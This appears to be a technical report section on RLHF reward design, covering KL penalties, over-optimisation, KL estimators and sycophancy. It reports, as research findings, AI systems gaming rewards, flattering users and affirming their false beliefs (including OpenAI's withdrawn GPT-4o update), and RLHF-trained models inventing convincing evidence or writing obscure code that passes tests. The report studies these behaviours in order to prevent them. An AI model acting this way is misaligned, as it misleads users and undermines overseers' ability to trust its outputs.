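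For open questions, factual precision is often the easier reward to earn, because a policy can say little or change the subject. The intent gate from the Marlow example would reward precision only when the response addresses what the user asked. The reply about Leon Wildes would then earn nothing for its accurate account of immigration law. Answer B would still beat answer A, so the designer would also need to reward coverage above the threshold.

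## Setting the KL penalty and keeping training stable

Once each response has a single reward, the designer must choose β, the weight of the KL penalty. A high β keeps the policy close to the reference model and limits how much it learns from the reward, while a low β leaves the policy freer to learn to exploit flaws in the reward. A value that works in one training run can fail in another, partly because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward.

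### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Regularization*, another chapter of the textbook, derives in a few lines. Maximising E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the same as minimising

E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y) / β]

Now define a new policy, π*, by reweighting the reference model:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the quantity to be minimised turns it into KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), averaged over the prompts. Z does not depend on the policy, so only the KL term can be reduced. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

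If the reward is a sum, the exponential splits into a product:

exp((r_intent + r_fact) / β) = exp(r_intent / β) · exp(r_fact / β)

Each signal multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. Suppose a user asks who Ines Marlow was, and the reference model can give only three responses. The rewards below are invented and already include their weights.

| | Flawed biography | Accurate biography | General facts about bridges |
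|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| r_intent + r_fact | 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 |
| Factors at β = 0.5 | 1.82 × 1.35 | 2.46 × 2.46 | 1.11 × 2.72 |
| **Optimal policy, β = 0.5** | **0.41** | **0.51** | **0.08** |
| **Optimal policy, β = 0.1** | **0.02** | **0.97** | **0.01** |

Multiplying the factors allows the same trade-offs as adding the rewards. Because no factor is ever zero, a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on the other.

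The facts about bridges receive a higher reward than the flawed biography, but they remain less likely at both values of β because the biography was six times as likely under the reference model. They become more likely than the biography only when β falls below about 0.056. A low β therefore increases the effect of small differences in reward, including those caused by a badly chosen weight.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because the normalizing constant Z cancels it. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so β values from papers with different reward scales are not directly comparable. GRPO also changes the scale of the rewards relative to the KL penalty, because its usual implementation divides only the rewards by the group's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the rewards count 20 times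 as much against the penalty as they would without the division.

A designer can also use more than one reference model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy then starts from a weighted geometric mean of the reference probabilities. If one model gives a response a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.01, the equally weighted geometric mean is about 0.06, compared with an ordinary average of about 0.2. Adding a careful second model could therefore lower the probability of answers that are likely under a fluent but careless one.

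### Pass/fail rewards and short answers

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing response by exp(1/β), leaves the failing ones unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Since every passing response gets the same reward, their probabilities relative to each other don't change. If the reference model is three times as likely to write one passing response as another, so is the optimal policy.

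It can still favour short answers, because they pass more often. Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers are detailed and 5% of those pass, while 10% are terse and 80% of those pass. Out of every 100 answers, 4.5 are detailed and pass, and 8 are terse and pass. Terse answers make up 64% of what passes, so their share rises as β falls:

| β | Share of terse answers |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% |
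| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| Close to 0 | 64% |

In Binary RAR's KL ablation, Chen, Asai and colleagues got short, uninformative answers with a β of 0.001 but not with 0.003. The short answers lowered both the hallucination rate and the win rate on AlpacaEval.

The ablation probably used their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they trained with β = 0.003 in the main experiments. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, the setting that failed in the ablation, and its AlpacaEval score barely changed. So 0.001 isn't too low for every model, and a designer can't assume that a β that works for one model will work even for a smaller one in the same family. The smaller model makes more factual errors, so fewer of its detailed answers pass, which may be why it needs a stronger penalty.

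The formula for π* can't explain the difference between the two settings. It multiplies the odds of a passing answer by about 10^145 at β = 0.003 and by about 10^434 at β = 0.001, so the optimal policy would almost never fail in either case. Training stops long before the policy reaches that optimum, typically after 2,000 steps in this study, so β must matter through its effect on how the policy changes during training.

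The version of GRPO in the Binary RAR paper directly favours short answers during training because it divides each response's contribution by its length. If two passing answers have the same advantage and one has 50 tokens and the other 500, each token of the short one gets ten times as much reinforcement. The updates change the odds between these two answers, although the optimal policy would keep them fixed.

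### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation sets in when the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters because human labels would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

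The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

gold score = d · (a − b · d), when choosing the best of n responses

gold score = d · (a − b · log d), for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the size of the smaller reward model and the amount of data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n selection peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4, the gain is back to zero.

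Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training but didn't over-optimise more.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher measured reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warned that this finding could be sensitive to their training settings, and they ran most of their experiments without a penalty.

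DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that it and similar methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits their win rates. Correcting for length during training didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed a budget B, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

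√min(log M, B)

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises log M by 25% and the achievable gain by only about 12%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the rule accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. The tests used best-of-n selection and direct reweighting of responses, so a full reinforcement learning run may not follow the same curve.

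Both studies also define the gold model as correct. The smaller reward models make errors because they have limited data or capacity. More comparisons reduce those errors, but they don't help with false details that human raters can't spot.

### Errors that the penalty can't contain

A KL penalty is meant to limit harm by keeping the policy close to the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this works depends on how often the reward is wildly wrong. The paper models the reward as true quality plus an error. If the error has a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, huge errors are extremely rare. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, they are still rare, but common enough that staying close to the reference model may not prevent harm.

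Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the reference model except that it occasionally writes a response whose reward is far too high. The table shows two ways to raise the average reward by 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that the reference model writes a response whose reward is too high by more than t is 1/t², and in the light-tailed case it is e^(−t).

| Size of error | How often the policy exploits it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
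|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% of responses | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% of responses | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can exploit larger errors less often, which keeps the average reward high while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The responses are no better than before, and a KL penalty hardly discourages the change. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 whether the policy exploits large errors rarely or smaller ones often. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

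Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. On ordinary generated text, the 7-billion-parameter Starling model's scores looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the reference model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Using it in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of more than 13. This failure therefore looks unlikely with those models, but Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption.

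A bounded reward rules out this failure. Factual precision, checklist scores and pass/fail verdicts all have a maximum, so the risk comes from an unbounded preference score. A designer can pass each response's score through a bounded function such as σ. This has to happen before averaging, because Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average reward doesn't help. They also expect problems from the common practice of adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target. If the reward error is heavy-tailed, the policy can find ever more extreme exploits at the same KL divergence while quality falls.

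Bounded rewards can still misjudge answers, and no value of β corrects these errors. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, 27 are right and pass, and 14 are wrong and pass. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy's error rate falls from 70% to 34% but no lower, because right and wrong answers that pass get the same reward.

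Actual training can do better or worse than this floor, because what the policy learns on one prompt affects others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied this with rewards that accept some exploits as well as correct answers. In one setting, learning across prompts suppressed the exploits, and raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit, cutting accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In another, the exploits completely replaced the correct answers. A strong penalty holds the policy to the reference model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if training would otherwise reach a worse mix.

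*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general objection that keeping the policy closer to the reference model still leaves it maximising the wrong reward. It proposes correcting the reward first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends both correcting the reward and keeping the policy close to the reference model, since even a corrected reward will fail under unlimited optimisation.

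### Whether to use a penalty at all

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, but some developers have dropped it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models trained without it, and the Wasserstein paper cites successful reasoning runs without it.

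Research reviewed by Lambert makes the two practices easier to reconcile. It suggests that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses tends to find, among the many policies that solve a new task, one close to where it started. In one navigation task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under a changed set of directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. In another study, the KL divergence on the new task's prompts closely predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model had lost (R² = 0.96), so KL is worth tracking even in a run that doesn't penalise it.

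The reasoning runs cited in the Wasserstein paper include one with rule-based rewards, and a program that checks a final answer is hard to exploit. A reward built from learned preferences and a language-model verifier can be exploited in many more ways, so dropping the KL penalty seems unwise there. The Binary RAR ablation is direct evidence that even a modest reduction in the penalty can do damage.

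### Reward shift and clipping

Even a reward model that is accurate on its training data can fail on the responses the policy learns to write. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error for rewards between 0 and 1:

error in average reward ≤ C · (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data)

C measures how far the policy has moved from the responses in that data. If the prompts are the same and the reference model wrote the responses, C² is the sum of π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x) over all responses, averaged over the prompts. In the three-response example, C is 1.10 at β = 0.5 and 1.77 at β = 0.1. A typical error of 0.1 on the training data could therefore grow to up to 0.11 at β = 0.5 and 0.18 at β = 0.1. Collecting new preference labels on the current policy's responses lowers C without restricting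 how far the policy can move from the reference model.

The second part of their analysis concerns clipping in the KL estimate. Developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses, and a single response with an extreme value of log(π/π_ref) can destabilise an update. Many therefore clip the logarithm to a range from −τ to τ. With τ at 5, a response that the policy has made e^12 times as likely as the reference model did receives a penalty of 5β instead of 12β. An exploit that adds more than 5β to the reward therefore outweighs the penalty, however far the policy moves. Collecting more responses reduces the random error in the estimate but doesn't remove the bias from clipping.

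Tang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing τ from the number of prompts n and responses per prompt k. For 95% confidence, the share of responses to clip is

2 · (√(log 80 / 2n) + √(log 80 / 2nk))

With 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each, this rule means clipping the most extreme 4%. With a training batch of 64 prompts, it means clipping half, which would greatly weaken the penalty. The rule comes from a worst-case bound, so it suits large samples better than single batches. Its useful lesson is that a designer with more samples should clip less.

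### Penalising uncertainty

A KL penalty charges a response for being unlike the reference model's, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, add a charge for unreliability itself. They point out that training sometimes samples a bad response that the policy considers unlikely. The ratio π/π_ref can then be small, so the KL term charges little for the response or even rewards it. Their objective gives each response

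r − β₁ · log(π/π_ref) − β₂ · u

where r is the average score from several reward models and u is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose five models score response A at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B at 4.0, 1.0, 3.5, 0.5 and 3.0. B has the higher average, 2.4 against 2.0. With β₂ at 0.5, the disagreement costs B about 0.70 and A only 0.03, so A comes out ahead.

Training five full reward models takes a lot of compute, so the team trained five small sets of extra weights on top of one shared model and added a loss term that pushes those sets apart. Without that term, disagreement among the five models was much less useful for telling good responses from over-optimised ones. The ensemble also raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 2 from 68.5% to 72.0%. On a summarisation task, a policy trained on the average score alone over-optimised badly according to a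 larger gold model, and the uncertainty penalty eliminated this.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can lower the reward too much for good but unusual responses. A more serious limit for factuality is that the penalty detects gaps in the preference data but not errors in it. All five models learn from the same preferences, so if the raters missed a false detail, the models will give it similarly high scores and u will be close to zero.

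### How the software estimates KL

The exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from samples. Three estimators are common. With ℓ = log(π/π_ref) for a sampled token, they are

k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ² / 2, k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

Suppose the next token is one of two words:

| | First word | Second word | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
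| Policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Reference model's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| k1 | 0.69 | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The true divergence is 0.33, so k1 and k3 are correct on average, and k3 is less noisy here because it is never negative. GRPO uses k3 partly for this reason. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient.

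*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares KL estimators used in the reward and in the loss. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Putting k1 in the loss, where the software differentiates it, amounts to having no penalty. Using k3 in the loss, as GRPO does, gives a biased gradient.

The bias matters most for tokens that the policy has made much more likely, which is where exploits occur. The correct gradient resists a token in proportion to ℓ, while k3 in the loss resists it in proportion to 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1. The two strengths are 2.3 and 0.9 for a token that the policy has made ten times as likely, and 6.9 and 0.999 for one it has made a thousand times as likely. GRPO's penalty therefore resists extreme drift only slightly more than moderate drift. Binary RAR also uses this form, which is another reason not to copy its β into a system that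 computes the penalty differently.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends putting k1 in the reward and reports that this generalised much better to unfamiliar tests than k3 in the loss. It also warns that popular training libraries average the loss over tokens differently, so the same recipe gives different results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that k2 in the loss also has the correct gradient, provided the responses come from the current policy and not a slightly older copy.

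### Groups whose responses all score the same

With a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns from a group only if it contains both passes and failures. At a pass rate of p with G responses per group, the chance of that is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

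Uniform groups waste computation and also change the effect of the KL penalty. If the penalty is in the loss and two-thirds of the groups are uniform, the penalty acts on every group while the reward acts on only a third, so the policy drifts back towards the reference model on the prompts that are hardest for it. Moving the penalty into the reward creates a different problem. The responses in a uniform group then differ only in their KL penalties, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages.

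The simplest remedies are to generate more responses for hard prompts, to drop prompts that the policy always passes or always fails, as Guo and colleagues did for instruction following, and to skip the update for uniform groups. A graded second signal such as coverage also breaks ties, though it doesn't make up for the missing factual signal. DPO has a similar problem, and Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't build preference pairs from Binary RAR because many prompts produced few usable pairs.

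### Minimum lengths and supervised warm-up

Giving no reward below a minimum length is the obvious defence against shrinking answers, but it introduces another source of instability. In the earlier example, it would remove the terse answers that made up 64% of what passed, lowering the pass rate from 12.5% to 4.5% and the share of useful groups of eight from 66% to 31%. The policy may also learn to pad terse answers with safe filler, even when a user has asked a yes-or-no question and needs a short reply. A minimum that varies with the prompt is safer, and a coverage checklist is safer still because filler doesn't satisfy it.

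Designers who train on stored preference pairs can control for length by choosing pairs of similar length. In their DPO baseline, Chen, Asai and colleagues paired the most and least factual responses only if the two lengths differed by less than 10%, so that the model couldn't learn to prefer a particular length.

Some behaviours are too rare in the reference model to be learned through reinforcement learning. The formula for π* multiplies existing probabilities, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero, and training can't reinforce a response it never samples. If the reference model outputs "I don't know" once in a thousand responses, a group of eight contains an abstention only 0.8% of the time. A short supervised stage that raises the rate to 5% increases the group's chance to 34%. Binary RAR didn't need this stage because Qwen3 could already express uncertainty.

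The reference model should normally be a frozen copy of the policy taken after the warm-up. Otherwise the KL penalty will discourage the behaviour the policy has just learned. The warm-up should be brief, because supervised training disturbs existing abilities more than reinforcement learning does. It should use the model's own answers where possible, as Lin and colleagues did for fact-based prompts.

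## When the user's wishes or beliefs conflict with the facts

In most conversations, r_intent and r_fact favour the same response because the user wants a correct answer. They can conflict in four common cases. The examples use the fictional Arden Bridge, which opened in 1931.

| Case | What a simple intent signal rewards | What a simple fact signal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: "It opened in 1932, right?" | Saying yes | Saying 1931 |
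| Reassurance: "My essay says 1932 and I've handed it in. Tell me it's fine." | Comfort, including "it's fine" | Pointing out the wrong date |
| Fiction or persuasion: a story set at the bridge's opening in 1890 | Invention | Removing the invented details |
| False premise: "Why did it take until 1932 to open?" | An explanation of the delay | Correcting the date, or never mentioning it |

A user who wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1932 and asks about it presumably wants the right date, so the factuality and intent signals need not conflict. They do conflict if the intent extractor copies the user's words into a checklist item such as "confirms that the bridge opened in 1932".

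When a user wants reassurance, factuality and user intent can conflict only over the claims the response uses to comfort them. Some of these claims satisfy both, such as "One wrong date rarely ruins an essay", which is kind and true. When a user asks for a fictional story, the two conflict in nearly every sentence, even though the story misleads nobody.

The factuality and user-intent signals can both easily miss a false premise. If a user asks about money troubles during construction but gets the date wrong, a reply can answer the question without stating the date, so a verifier that checks only the response's own claims finds no error.

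### How preference data comes to favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The team also asked the assistants to analyze 15 famous poems, each attributed to the wrong poet. All of them could name the right poet when asked, but they often repeated the user's mistake in their analysis.

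To look for a cause, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, on 23 features. They measured how well each feature predicted the rater's choice, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was small, since no feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

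On 266 common misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096.

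Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of several responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased two. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer a theory that helps explain such results. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the optimal policy satisfies

odds of agreeing = reference model's odds × (m_agree / m_correct)

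Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and m_correct is the same average over its correcting ones. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's responses agree with the user, that corrections always score 1, and that agreeing responses score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3.

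| β | m_agree / m_correct | Responses that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | n/a | 20% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 17% |
| 1 | 1.07 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 58% |

The same reward model therefore makes the policy less sycophantic at a high β but much more sycophantic at a low β. A designer who compares only the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses will miss this reversal. The theory also implies that a reference model that almost never agrees with a false belief will hardly change, so solid knowledge gives some protection.

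Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

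Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also label the responses, because a user with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. This is relevant to Lambert's open question of whether users should label responses to their own prompts.

But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether a user's claim was valid, then how much each response agreed with it. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

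| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. But their conclusion fits Chatbot Arena poorly, because the largest margin in favor of agreement there, among the categories they list, is for invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict this result, since Chatbot Arena's raters are users voting on answers to their own prompts, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

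Using a language-model judge instead of human raters can still reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they thought likely to encourage sycophancy. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of GRPO, 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics for the opposite values. The gap is modest, and rubrics for randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. Still, an intent checklist is this kind of rubric, so designers should check for items that reward agreement under labels such as social harmony.

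Telling a model more about the user can also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. Jin and colleagues personalised their training with a summary of the user's preferences, which could have a similar effect.

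### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, and the company thinks it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

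OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish the reward weights or the separate effect of each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the thumbs data caused. The account is still plausible, because an added signal can dilute the others even if their weights stay the same, and Meta's heart-reaction reward also favoured a warm tone over helpfulness.

Before release, offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. Its A/B tests use thumbs ratings among their measures, so a policy that had learned to please users would do well both in training and in the test meant to catch its faults.

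### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

A policy could also learn to make its wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 7-billion-parameter models. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, raters had ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it had large effects on the raters:

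| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model's code became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote, even when it was wrong.

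Later work has seriously weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In the December 2025 version on the forum LessWrong, they acknowledge that their own evidence isn't comprehensive.

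The programming result is weak evidence about preferences because its reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human judgement. It's therefore an open question whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead raters. Even before RLHF, raters who had the passage in front of them accepted 41 to 47% of wrong answers, which is worrying enough.

### Scoring pressure and evidence separately

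If a policy changes its answer when a user insists that a bridge opened in 1932, it may be yielding to pressure or responding to evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to distinguish the two. For each question, they wrote two passages of evidence supporting opposite answers. They then added a user who asserts one of the answers with increasing authority, for example as a student, an economist and a Nobel laureate. The reference model's answers from each passage without any pressure serve as baselines.

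A small model compares the policy's response with the baseline for the same passage. It estimates the probability e that the baseline supports the response and the probability c that the two contradict each other. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

- pressure resistance: 1 − c
- context fidelity: e
- factual correctness: e, for maths and physics only
- position consistency: e − c, only when the passage opposes the user's claim
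- an agreement penalty, subtracted from the total: 1 if the response hedges, plus the probability that the response supports the user's claim

Suppose a user who claims to be a bridge historian insists on 1932, and the passage says 1931. With idealised probabilities of 0 and 1, a weight of 1 on every term, and the date treated as a factual question, three possible responses score as follows:

| | "1931" | "You're right, 1932" | "Both dates have support" |
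|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Context fidelity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position consistency | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Agreement penalty | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **−2** | **0** |

If the passage supports 1932 instead, the model should agree with the user. Agreeing scores only 2, because the agreement penalty applies even when the user is correct. At these weights, it still scores higher than a vague reply, but a larger penalty could discourage the model from agreeing when the user is right.

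Mohsin and colleagues removed one component at a time while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

| Removed | Drift under pressure (lower is better) | Match with baseline (higher is better) | Change when evidence is reversed (higher is better) | Hedging and agreement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.031 | 0.182 | 0.421 | 0 |
| Pressure resistance | **0.155** | 0.175 | 0.408 | 0.007 |
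| Context fidelity | 0.048 | **0.093** | 0.413 | 0 |
| Position consistency | 0.037 | 0.171 | **0.243** | 0 |
| Agreement penalty | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.419 | **0.287** |
| Factual correctness | 0.040 | **0.152** | 0.417 | 0 |
| Supervised warm-up | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.201 | 0.093 |

Removing a reward term mainly damages one measure, but this is weaker evidence that each term governs a separate behaviour than Mohsin and colleagues suggest. The measures come from the same small model and closely mirror the terms, so we would expect removing a term to damage mainly the measure that mirrors it. On maths and physics questions, two of the terms are also the same quantity, e, so removing either one only lowers the weight on e.

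The measures are uncertain. The paper defines the third as an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative, but reports a value of −0.78 for it after the supervised warm-up. An appendix instead defines it as a correlation. On factual questions, this Llama model's drift under pressure barely changed with the full method, going from 0.030 before training to 0.031 after.

The better evidence comes from the test questions that Sharma and colleagues wrote, which apply pressure in ways the training data didn't include. After training, the share of cases in which a suggested wrong answer swayed the model fell by about 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested. Llama 3.1 was still swayed in 55.0% of cases, down from 71.5%. Mohsin and colleagues report no improvement where avoiding sycophancy requires the model to challenge a premise. The models also got no better at resisting emotional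 pressure on questions of opinion.

An early run failed because the answers shrank. By step 400 the average response was under 60 tokens long, and the KL divergence from the reference model had jumped to 0.74. According to Mohsin and colleagues, learning stops because short, hedged replies all score about the same. This explains why the policy got stuck but not why its replies became short and hedged. The pressure-resistance term may have contributed, because it gives a nearly maximal score to a short reply that contradicts nothing. The team fixed the problem with a supervised warm-up, a KL weight of 0.2 and a rule that any response under 60 words gets no reward.

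This reward measures whether an answer follows the evidence, not whether it is true. When a question has only one right answer, one of the two passages must support a wrong answer, and the policy gets more reward for following that passage. That's reasonable if the designer can vouch for the evidence, but a user can also supply a misleading passage, so the designer would still need a verifier to judge the passage itself.

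### Ignoring an agreeable tone

Another approach is to make the reward model itself less sensitive to agreeable phrasing. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) proposes a method called CausalRM, which splits the reward model's representation of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second predictor is used to predict the raters' preference from the other part, and training removes the information that makes those predictions accurate. That part should then contain features that are irrelevant to quality, such as length or tone.

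To test for what they call sycophantic bias, the team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They also added it to a random 30% of the test responses. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points on familiar kinds of data and 5.8 points on unfamiliar ones, compared with a model trained on clean data. CausalRM's accuracy fell by 1.7 and 1.1 points.

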